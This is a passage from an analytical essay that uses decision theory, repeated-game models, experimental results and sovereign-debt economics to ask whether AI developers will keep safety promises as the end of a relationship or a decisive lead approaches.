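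Someone who keeps promises because of a calculation may break one if the calculation changes. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* illustrates this with two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs because he finds murder abhorrent, while Bob refrains only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew, since Bob might misjudge the risk, or correctly judge that in one case there was none. Bob wants patients, so he has a reason to acquire a *side constraint*, a rule that he will not break even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. The essay argues that people likewise trust an organisation more if it avoids a practice because it is wrong than if it does so for the sake of public relations.

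Readers of the essay asked why Bob would not simply pretend. The reply, much like Gauthier's, was that people can partly read one another. It is harder to explain how Bob could make the change permanent, since he made it for good reasons and could reverse it if he found better ones. The essay advises people to stop overriding ordinary moral intuitions, which may help those who have them.

Bob's difficulty also affects FDT agents. They keep a promise when they think the other side's trust depended closely enough on their decision. B therefore has to judge both how A makes decisions and how well A thinks B can predict them. If A comes to believe that B was merely credulous, A no longer has FDT's reason to keep the promise, whereas Andrew's patients do not need to worry about what he thinks of their judgement.

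### Objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls some of the theory's recommendations insane. His main example is a person who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. An FDT agent may refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz answers that this person has already received one and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

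Whether an FDT agent refuses blackmail depends on how often the blackmailer mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, the demand is $1,000 and exposure would cost $1,000,000. Someone who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse is threatened only by mistake, so refusing is the better policy if the chance of that mistake is below one in a thousand. If the demand were $1, the chance would have to be below one in a million. Schwarz accepts that an FDT agent would pay a sufficiently unreliable blackmailer, but he still thinks it absurd to accept ruin to save a dollar when the blackmailer is very reliable. He admits that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

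Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people already at the cash machine, those who do not pay end up $1,000 richer than those who do, while among people still in the desert, those who would pay are more likely to survive. The two sides disagree about which group to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every *fair* problem they have constructed, meaning one whose outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they follow. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks any definition that gives this result will be tailored to FDT, because a causal decision theorist can say that the driver's earlier choice is outside the hitchhiker's control and so makes the problem unfair.

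His technical objection is more serious. If the FDT procedure produces "pay" for a given problem, that is a mathematical fact. To consider not paying, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true, and in ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. But they agree that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they describe working out what depends on what as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

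The agent also has to suppose something about FDT in general, not just about himself. In Schwarz's example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent would have children and be miserable. Some of his readers objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, since the father's own existence would not have depended on it in the same way. Schwarz was not persuaded, because the man in his example has only some reason to believe that the choices were the same.

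Schwarz also complained that the version he refereed did not explain how FDT relates to *Morals by agreement* or to Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, both of which it closely resembles. The 2017 paper does list Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* among its forerunners. The main difference is that Gauthier has to connect the choice of a disposition with each later act, whereas an FDT agent makes only one kind of choice. This makes FDT tidier, but it is unlikely to satisfy the Foole.

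Like Frank, Schwarz proposes changing what people care about and leaving causal decision theory as it is. A hitchhiker who would give more than $1,000 to avoid the shame of cheating his rescuer pays for ordinary causal reasons. To build an agent that succeeds in a world like ours, Schwarz would make it a causal reasoner that cares what happens to others. Such an agent would still do badly in the puzzle with the boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

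Defenders of FDT can adopt a more modest version that avoids supposing anything impossible. The agent starts with the act that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for processes that demonstrably match its own way of deciding, by checking whether two programs share the same code, testing them on many inputs, or examining a predictor's claimed record. It weights each match by the probability that it is real, and departs from the causal choice only when doing so has a higher expected payoff. Such an agent would cooperate with a faithful simulation of itself, but not with someone who predicts its choice from its nationality, because its decision does not affect its nationality.

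This pragmatic version answers much of the technical objection, but it gives less support for keeping promises. A perceptive person's prediction falls somewhere between the simulation and the guess from nationality, since it depends on how the agent actually decides, but only loosely. The pragmatic agent will often find this connection too weak to act on and do whatever a causal reasoner would do. So the most defensible form of FDT makes the least difference when people predict each other by judging character, which is the situation that matters most for promises between people and companies.

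### Who predicts an organisation?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat making credible contracts and alliances as a problem of reasoning about imperfect predictors. They expect this problem to become common among AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. A company is much harder to predict than a program, and the people who rely on its promises differ greatly in how well they can observe how it makes decisions.

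People who read a developer's safety framework know little about how its board would decide under pressure. Suppose that half of them would believe the pledge if the developer were going to keep it, and 40 per cent if it were not. With the payoffs of the promise game, the developer gets 2 from a policy of keeping the pledge and 2.6 from a policy of breaking it, so an FDT agent would break it unless it expected later consequences. A senior engineer who has worked beside the founders for years can better predict what they will do. If she would have joined a company that meant its promise about safety research and turned down one that did not, FDT gives the founders a reason to keep that promise, even if she can do nothing for them now. FDT thus supports promises to insiders more strongly than promises to the public, who have the fewest means of retaliation.

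The argument also has a serious gap when applied to organisations, because their character can change with their leaders. When the engineer decided to join, she was predicting the people then in charge, so her trust did not depend on how a new chief executive would decide five years later. If that person breaks the promise, they can accept FDT completely and still find that it gives no reason to honour their predecessor's word.

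A charter that outsiders can read and new leaders cannot easily amend would close part of the gap. But a board that follows causal decision theory would keep a promise written into such a charter as reliably as one that follows FDT, so FDT would not make the promise more reliable.

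## When the last round is in sight

Reputation gives a promiser a reason to keep its promise only if somebody can reward or punish it in a later round. Suppose A and B know that they will play the promise game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exactly ten times. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both break their promises in it, as they would in a one-shot game. A then gains nothing by keeping its promise in the ninth round, because B will break its promise in the tenth whatever A does. The same is true for B, so both break their promises in the ninth round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each side ends up with 10 units, instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had kept their promises throughout.

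This is backward induction over a whole relationship. The result is the same even if both sides value the tenth round as highly as the first, or play a thousand rounds.

The argument requires that the last round can end in only one way. Suppose that after the tenth round A and B each decide whether to recommend the other to future partners. If both do, each gains 3. If only one does, that side loses 1 and the other gains nothing. Mutual recommendation and mutual silence are both equilibria, so each side can credibly plan to recommend a partner who has kept every promise and to say nothing about one who has not. Breaking a promise in the tenth round now gains 2 in that round and loses 3 afterwards. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions a long enough finite game has equilibria close to almost any average outcome that gives each player at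 least what it could secure alone. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet those conditions because it has a single equilibrium. A known end therefore threatens a promise less if the parties will still need something from each other after the promise falls due.

### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a game in which backward induction gives an answer few people can believe. A chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one at a time. If a rival stays out, the chain gets 2 and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival 1, or start a price war, which costs each of them 1. The chain would like every rival to expect a price war. But a price war with the last rival would deter nobody, so the chain will share with it, and the last rival enters. Fighting the second-to-last rival cannot change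 that, so the chain will share with that rival too, and it also enters. By the same reasoning every rival enters and the chain never fights.

Wolitzky asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the first 100 entered and the chain fought all of them. By backward induction, the rival should still enter, even though the prediction that the chain would not fight has been wrong 100 times in a row. The same puzzle applies to promises, because keeping a promise, like carrying out the chain's threat, is against one's interest when the time comes.

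Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proposed a solution in 1982, in which rivals suspect, however slightly, that the chain is a commitment type that always fights. If an ordinary chain shared the market even once, it would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter. So while many rivals remain, it would fight any that entered, and they stay out because they expect this.

Suppose rivals start with a 1 per cent belief that the chain always fights. With the payoffs above, a rival stays out if it thinks a price war at least 50 per cent likely. Rivals then stay out until six are left, whether the series began with 20 or 1,000. The first of those six enters, and an ordinary chain fights it only about 31 per cent of the time. If the chain fights, the next rival's belief rises to about 3 per cent, and the chain may benefit from its reputation a little longer, but it certainly shares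 the market with the last rival.

### Why a small doubt is enough

The same idea works for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose B believes A is probably an opportunist, but that there is a small chance, *q*, that A can play only tit for tat. A player using tit for tat keeps the first promise and then copies whatever the other side did last.

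If A breaks a promise just after B has kept its own, B learns that A is an opportunist and both sides break every promise from then on, so A gets 5 once and 1 a round afterwards. If A keeps playing tit for tat, B has a reason to keep its promises, because if A really is a tit-for-tat player, B will get 3 in every remaining round. The more rounds remain, the more that chance is worth to B. An opportunistic A gets nearly as much as B does by copying tit for tat, so with enough rounds left it prefers to keep doing so.

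For the payoffs of the promise game, their result implies that neither side breaks a promise while more than 3 + 6/*q* rounds remain, ignoring any equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on. This threshold is 63 rounds if *q* is 10 per cent and 603 if it is 1 per cent. It does not depend on the length of the game, so a 1 per cent doubt guarantees that promises are kept in at least about 94 per cent of the rounds in a game of 10,000, but guarantees nothing in a game of 100. The four economists say that their bound is loose, and give a case in which it allows ten rounds of breaches when only the last round should have one.

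Cooperation still fails near the end because an opportunist has fewer rounds left in which to profit from pretending to be trustworthy. In the last round it gains nothing by pretending, so it breaks its promise. B can foresee this and becomes less willing to keep its own promises in the rounds just before.

Cooperation can last even when B knows that A is an opportunist, as long as A is not sure that B knows. A will then play tit for tat until near the end in the hope of deceiving B, and B will act as if deceived because that is better for B too.

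Doubts about conscience are less effective. Suppose B thinks that A may be like the cook in Frank's restaurant, who would rather keep a promise than cheat someone who has kept theirs. If everybody knows that B has no such feelings, B's doubt makes no difference. B will break its promise in the last round, so even an A with a conscience will break its own to avoid getting 0, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If each side thinks the other may have a conscience, there is an equilibrium in which both keep their promises until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria in which they do not. So near a known end, a company with a conscience may do no better than one without if everybody knows that its partner has none.

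Cooperation can also survive a known end if players ignore small gains, as Skyrms (2022) describes in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*. In a hundred rounds of the promise game against a partner who follows grim trigger, a player gets 300 by keeping every promise and 302 by breaking only the last. A player might ignore that difference, but with two rounds left the choice is between 6 and 8, which is harder to ignore. Players may also be unable to follow a strategy that requires counting a hundred rounds, though this is very unlikely to be true of a company. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if there is a very slight lack of common knowledge about how many rounds there will be.

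### What people do when they know the end

These models explain how rational players could cooperate in a finite game, and experiments can test whether people behave that way. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas for money, never meeting the same partner in more than one game. In some sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. With a three in four chance of continuing, games lasted four rounds on average. In other sessions, subjects played games of exactly four rounds, so Dal Bó could separate the effect of an open future from that of a longer game.

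Subjects cooperated 9 per cent of the time in one-round games and 38 per cent of the time when there was a three in four chance of another round. In the final round of games of fixed length, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. They also cooperated more in the first round when the game had a random end than when it had a fixed end and the same expected length, so they seem to have taken a fixed end into account from the start.

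Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs when the chance of continuing was one half. In one game, mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points, mutual defection 45, and defecting against a cooperator 100. The threshold for grim trigger was therefore (100 − 75)/(100 − 45), or 0.45. In the other game, the payoffs were 65, 35 and 100, so the threshold was 0.54. Both players cooperated almost 19 per cent of the time in the first game and less than 3 per cent in the second. This fits the theory well, although 19 per cent is low for a game in which cooperation was an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) later found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience.

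Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied games with known endings. In their experiment, 212 New York University students each played 20 or 30 games, changing partners between games. Every game had either four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. The experiment used two sets of payoffs, an "easy" one and a "difficult" one in which players gained more by defecting and lost more when cheated.

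Cooperating until someone defected was better than always defecting only if a player was confident enough that the partner would do the same. The second column of the table gives the minimum confidence needed, and the other columns give the percentage of students who cooperated.

| Game | Confidence needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
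| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Students began by cooperating about equally often in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, which required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate. They seem to have cooperated because the possible gains from the remaining rounds were worth the risk. Many people had assumed that longer games produce more cooperation because players find it hard to reason back through many rounds, but in that case students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

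Over time, most students settled on a plan of cooperating until a particular round and defecting from then on. A student who expects the partner to defect in round five does best to defect in round four, and the partner can reason the same way. Students learned this reasoning, called backward induction, slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most commonly broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round game, it survived in the early rounds but was still declining.

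Nash had predicted much of this in his reply to Flood, expecting "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end" of a long game. *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, reports that subjects also generally predicted their partners' behaviour accurately, and that they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with and without a fixed end.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model. Subjects played twenty games of ten rounds, and in one version they had a 50 per cent chance of meeting a computer that played tit for tat. Cooperation was highest in that version, as the model predicts. By the end of the session, subjects in all the ten-round versions cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time in the first round and less than 10 per cent in the last. A later experiment by Cox and colleagues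 went against the model. They showed players how their partners had behaved in earlier games, which should have reduced the doubt that sustains cooperation, but cooperation increased.

Boards make decisions in groups, so it matters whether groups behave like individuals. Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee in which two-person teams discussed each move. The teams defected earlier than individuals and their cooperation unravelled faster, though it did not disappear. In their discussions, the teams aimed to defect one round before their opponents, without considering that the opponents might be planning the same.

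These results favour the repeated-game account as a description of most people. The same students who cooperated 88 per cent of the time at the start of a game did so 3 per cent of the time at the end, which is unlikely if a general habit of cooperating was guiding them. However, the experiments are not a close match for promises, because the players were anonymous and had not promised each other anything.

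### An end that nobody can date

Most relationships have no end date that everyone knows. Nash saw that "an indeterminate stop point" has the same effect as valuing the future less. Suppose each round lasts a quarter of a year, the parties value the next quarter at 99 per cent of this one, and the relationship has a constant chance *s* of ending after each quarter. The discount factor is then 0.99 × (1 − *s*), and the relationship lasts 1/*s* quarters on average.

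If they expect two years, or eight quarters, the chance of stopping each quarter is one in eight and the discount factor is 0.99 × 0.875, or about 0.87. If they expect 24 years, or 96 quarters, the chance is about 1 per cent and the discount factor is about 0.98. The table shows how each factor affects A in the promise game when B will retaliate permanently. In that game, A normally gains 2 units by breaking a promise.

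| Expected time left | Discount factor | Largest one-off gain that retaliation deters | Longest that breaches can stay hidden and still not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.495 | just under 2 units | none |
| 2 years | 0.87 | 13 units | 4 quarters |
| 24 years | 0.98 | 96 units | 33 quarters |

Forecasts of advanced AI can differ by two decades. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives before 2100. The institute's forecast is for a far more demanding event, because its definition requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither event necessarily ends a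 developer's relationships. A company with a very capable model may still need customers, electricity, chips and government permission, and the date that matters here is when it stops needing them.

If a developer treats one of these dates as the likely end, even an expected two years leaves the discount factor well above the 0.5 that an ordinary promise requires. Deterrence weakens first for hidden breaches. If outsiders take five quarters to discover that a developer has been skipping the tests it promised, the developer gains by skipping them when it expects two more years, but not when it expects 24. A government that can detect breaches within a few months would therefore do much to offset a short horizon. Retaliation also deters a much smaller range of large temptations when the horizon is short.

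The calculation assumes that the chance of stopping stays the same. If the end seems to be getting nearer, that chance rises each quarter and the discount factor falls, so a developer that has kept its promises for years may then have little reason to continue. If everyone knew a date by which the relationship had to end, backward induction would apply again from that date. The two sides may also have different forecasts. If a developer privately expects the relationship to last two more years and the legislature expects 24, the developer has less reason to keep its word than the legislature supposes.

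### Managers on their way out

A company may last long after the people who run it have left. A chief executive who expects to leave in about six months has a discount factor of 0.495, just below the threshold for the promise game, even if the company's own is 0.98. Lawyers call this the last-period (or final-period) problem, and it is most acute when directors are about to sell the company. American courts usually leave business decisions to directors, partly because directors who treat investors badly will find it harder to raise money and keep their jobs. Directors who will soon stop running the company have little reason to worry about either consequence.

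In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, ruled that once the sale of a company becomes inevitable, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. Revlon's directors had favoured a bidder who offered to support the value of the company's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue. The court said that the noteholders' contract already fixed their rights and that the directors could not favour them at the shareholders' expense.

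The ruling imposes a legal duty where there is no later round to encourage good conduct, but directors owe that duty to shareholders. It may make things worse for staff or members of the public who relied on an informal promise, because a board selling the company has little legal ground for accepting a lower price to honour it. Some companies choose a legal form that gives directors more discretion, such as the American public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

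Companies and buyers also write contracts that extend the game. A company may pay executives in shares they cannot sell until some years after they leave, and a buyer may hold back part of the sale price to cover problems that come to light later. The prospect of selling the company's name has a similar effect in Kreps's example. These devices work only if the breach becomes known before the last payment, and they protect only people whose losses would reduce that payment.

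### Would a disposition outlive the last round?

In the 1982 model, every opportunist breaks its promise in the last round, so anyone who keeps a promise then must be of another type. The last round is therefore the best place to look for a disposition to keep agreements. In that round, 3 or 4 per cent of students cooperated, which at first sight suggests that hardly anyone has this disposition.

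But most of those students by then had a partner who had already defected, and a constrained maximiser would defect against such a partner too. She would probably defect even against a partner who had cooperated so far because, with the promise game's payoffs, she cooperates only if there is at least a one in three chance that the other side will keep its promise. So the low figure is good evidence against a habit of cooperating with everyone, but weak evidence against Gauthier's theory.

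A better test is whether people refuse to defect first even when they know that this lowers their earnings. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. At first the players defected earlier as they gained experience, as students did in the shorter experiments, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this significantly reduced their earnings. Binmore's explanation, that people cooperate until they understand the game, is hard to apply to players with so much practice. This is only one experiment, and the sums at stake were small.

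In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, subjects met before playing, and about three quarters of their choices were cooperative, compared with 9 per cent in Dal Bó's anonymous one-round games. The payoffs differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they also suggest that people who have met will often cooperate even when no later round follows.

Convincing evidence that a company's leaders have a disposition to honour agreements would be a promise they kept after the other side had done its part, when breaking it would have been profitable and they knew nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. Such cases are rare, partly because leaders usually go on to other dealings after a company's last round. A founder who closes a business and repays customers when no court would have made him do so may be honest, or he may be planning to raise money for another business.

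Partners who learn what a company is like only in the last round learn it too late, because they have already relied on it. But companies go through many smaller endings long before then, as employees leave, contracts run out and joint projects close. How a developer treats former staff who have no more work to give it is some evidence of how it will treat other people once it no longer needs them. The evidence is stronger if the developer had no reason to expect its present staff to hear about that treatment.

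## When one moment decides everything

When a contract runs out or a chief executive retires, the relationship ends but neither side becomes much stronger. The Foole's heir gains a kingdom and at the same time escapes the people who might have punished him. An AI developer whose systems gave it a decisive advantage could likewise gain more from a breach and have less to fear from punishment. Reputation can still restrain a patient party when the prize is larger, but not when punishment no longer hurts that party, however patient it is.

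### A larger prize and a weaker punishment

Suppose the payoff for cheating a partner who keeps its promise rises from 5 to 50, and nothing else in the promise game changes. Under grim trigger, the discount factor must now be at least (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or 47/49, which is about 0.96 instead of 0.5. By the stopping-chance calculation used earlier, a developer that expects its relationships to last another 24 years has a discount factor of about 0.98, so it still does better by keeping its word. A developer that expects two more years has a discount factor of 0.87 and does better by breaking it. The break-even point is about eight years. Two developers with the same character could therefore treat the same promise differently because they expect the relationship to last for different lengths of time.

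Now suppose the payoff for a breach is 5 again, but punishment has become weaker. So far A has earned 1 in every round after a breach, because B breaks all its promises or refuses to deal. If A instead earns *w* in each of those rounds, keeping is at least as good as breaking when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *w*).

| A's payoff per round after a breach | Discount factor needed if the breach pays 5 | Discount factor needed if it pays 50 |
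|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 or more | No value below 1 is enough | No value below 1 is enough |

When *w* is 3, A earns as much after a breach as it would have earned by keeping its promises, so it collects the extra 2 and loses nothing later. Even a tiny gain would then make a breach worthwhile. If *w* is more than 3, patience strengthens the incentive to breach, because a patient party puts more weight on the better rounds that follow.

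A company may face one of these changes without the other. A one-off chance to sell its customers' data for a fortune raises the prize, but the company will still need customers afterwards. If a company's AI systems can do its staff's work, it has little to lose by breaking a promise to the staff, though it may also have little to gain. A developer may also face the two changes at different times. Before the decisive moment, the larger prize tempts it to break a promise to pause training, because doing so might win it the lead. A promise to share the gains falls due after it has the lead, when punishment may no longer work.

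The prospect of a decisive lead can make a developer behave better before it has one. It needs capital, staff and official permission to gain the lead, and it can get these only if people trust it. Its good conduct beforehand is therefore little evidence of how it will behave once it has the lead.

The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the British East India Company, which often began its operations in India by making deals with local factions. The company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler. Not long afterwards, the company itself effectively ruled Bengal. According to the site, many rulers have generously rewarded even foreign supporters, so supremacy does not always lead to betrayal, but it leaves supporters dependent on the ruler's character.

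### A borrower that no longer needs its lenders

A party can escape punishment without dominating everyone if it can find another source for what the people it let down used to supply. Economists have worked this out in detail for governments that borrow abroad.

Lenders can usually seize very little when a foreign government refuses to pay. In 1981 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued that small countries repay anyway because a defaulter would lose access to future loans, which it needs to get through bad years. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) replied in *Sovereign Debt* that this threat fails if the country can save. A country that has defaulted can still hold deposits abroad and buy insurance by paying in advance, so the insurer does not need to trust it.

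Suppose a country owes 100 at 5 per cent interest, and good and bad years are equally likely. It pays its lenders 25 in a good year and receives 15 from them in a bad one. Its payments average 5, which covers the interest, and the loan also protects it against bad years. In one good year it defaults and, instead of paying the lenders 25, pays 25 to a foreign insurer for a contract that returns 6.25 if the next year is good and 46.25 if it is bad. The contract returns 26.25 on average, which is the ordinary 5 per cent return on 25. The country then spends 25 on the same contract every year.

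| From the next year on | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| If the country had kept paying its lenders | Pays 25 | Receives 15 |
| After default, with prepaid insurance | Pays 18.75 | Receives 21.25 |

Defaulting costs the country nothing in the first year, because the country pays out 25 either way. After that, it is 6.25 better off every year, good or bad.

Bulow and Rogoff prove that any loan to a country resting on reputation alone reaches a point where the country does better to default. This happens when the debt is about as large as it will ever be relative to the market value of the country's future income. Lenders foresee this and do not lend. The country needs no wealth of its own to stop depending on its lenders, because it can use the repayments it withholds. A developer could do something similar if it promised to use part of its computing power for safety research, then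 used that power to build systems that replaced the people to whom it had made the promise.

The argument depends on the insurer keeping its word, and Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the insurer's country will enforce this. The argument also assumes that lenders compete. If one lender provides something that is hard to replace, reputation can support a loan, but only up to the cost of switching to another lender.

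Their second theorem covers lenders who can punish a defaulter directly, for example by obstructing its trade or seizing its foreign assets. Such lenders can safely lend as much as they expect those sanctions would cost the country, and a good repayment record doesn't raise that limit. The same reasoning applies if a default would damage the country's wider reputation. If it would start a trade war, for example, the country can borrow as much as the trade war would cost it. *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, a later paper, tries to revive reputation models of debt in this way.

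Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical studies which found that poor countries' access to credit depended on their trade and national income, and did not seem to depend on past repayment. This supports their view, though other economists still use reputation to explain lending. In the model of *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, a country's interest rate falls the longer it has been since its last default, as one would expect if lenders were gradually regaining confidence. But only governments of the commitment type, which are bound to repay, ever reduce their debt on balance.

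A legislature that lets a developer proceed in exchange for a promise of restraint is making something like a loan. By Bulow and Rogoff's reasoning, it should let the developer go only as far as it could still punish a breach directly when the promise falls due, perhaps by cutting off electricity, seizing computers or withdrawing a licence. The comparison probably understates the danger, because a country that defaults does not weaken its creditors' courts, whereas a developer with a decisive advantage might be able to resist the legislature's sanctions.

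### What a disposition would have to survive

Bulow and Rogoff's *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* sets aside "a sense of moral obligation" before listing three reasons why countries repay. A disposition to honour agreements is the kind of motive the paper sets aside. It does not rely on punishment, so it can survive when punishment stops working.

The case for constrained maximisation is weaker when the prize for a breach is larger. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, when a breach has a payoff of 50 the disposition is advantageous only if others trust constrained maximisers more than 24.5 times as often as they trust cheats. When the payoff is 5, they need only trust them more than twice as often. Under functional decision theory, a payoff of 50 means the other side must predict correctly more than 96 per cent of the time, and hardly anyone can judge a company's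 board that well. A board might still keep such a promise because its members would hate to break it, as Frank's cook would, but neither theory could show that this made them better off.

The disposition must also exist before people commit themselves in reliance on it. They need good reason to believe in it at that time, and it must still guide the promiser's actions when they can no longer respond. Each requirement is hard to meet for a developer that gains capital, staff and permission by promising restraint.

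Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If a company's leaders planned to settle their principles only after they had the lead, such recruits would have given up other offers for principles that did not exist, and the leaders would no longer gain anything by adopting them. A promise also has to specify in advance when the company must act. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The company would therefore decide for itself whether that condition had been met, and would have to do so when stopping might be most expensive.

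Restraint that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of a disposition than words are. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes him as saying that the company held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An ordinary opportunist would be reluctant to give up that much. But an opportunist who expected a much larger gain later might do so to keep people's trust, so sacrifices are weaker evidence when the expected gain is larger.

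In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The blogger points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. He nevertheless believes that something was postponed, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. His confidence therefore rests on that risk rather than on the company's character. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Index funds had to buy the shares at the day's close, so the announcement may explain only part of the rise. Still, investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would show restraint when doing so was very expensive.

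Amodei proposed one remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each leading developer, with much the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. This would help a great deal with promises that developers must keep now. But evaluators cannot observe how a board will behave once it no longer needs to let them in, though they might notice preparations for that day.

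The disposition to honour agreements must also last until the decisive moment. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) assumes that governments differ in how much they care about the future, that lenders cannot see this directly, and that it changes over time. Companies change in the same way when their leaders and owners do. Their policies can also be temporary by design. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said that self-regulation was not enough. This was candid, but it means that nobody should count on those steps being in force at a decisive moment.

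A company's disposition to honour agreements comes partly from staff who would refuse to help break them. AI developers can lose this restraint in a way other organisations do not, because a developer that gains its advantage by having AI systems do its engineers' work no longer needs the people who might have refused.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The calculations above support this objection. A chief executive who warns that immensely powerful systems are close is also predicting that companies, including his own, will soon be strongly tempted to break promises. People who believe him have more reason to ask for sanctions that will work whether or not he is sincere.

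### Is such a moment coming?

Even an unlikely decisive moment can weaken a promise. Suppose that A has some chance of gaining a permanent lead, worth 50 in every later round, but only if it breaks a promise to hold back. If the attempt fails, A earns the usual 1 a round. For a very patient A, keeping the promise yields an average of 3 a round and breaking it yields 1 + 49*m*, where *m* is the chance of success. Breaking is better if *m* is more than 2/49, or about 4 per cent. A party with a discount factor of 0.98 would not break the promise for a single prize of 50, but would break it for a one in twenty chance of earning 50 a round.

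The usual argument that one developer could gain such a lead is that AI will speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this process would sustain itself, meaning that better AI would keep accelerating progress even if developers added no more people or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index and has required roughly twice the research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, enough to double it over 4.5 points.

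The economists roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. The economists think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they also think each new point is adding more to research than the last, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

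*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and can stop amplifying itself as research gets harder. If the model is right, outsiders may learn of the change late. In the same model, improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is. Rapid progress of that kind would be less likely to leave one company far ahead.

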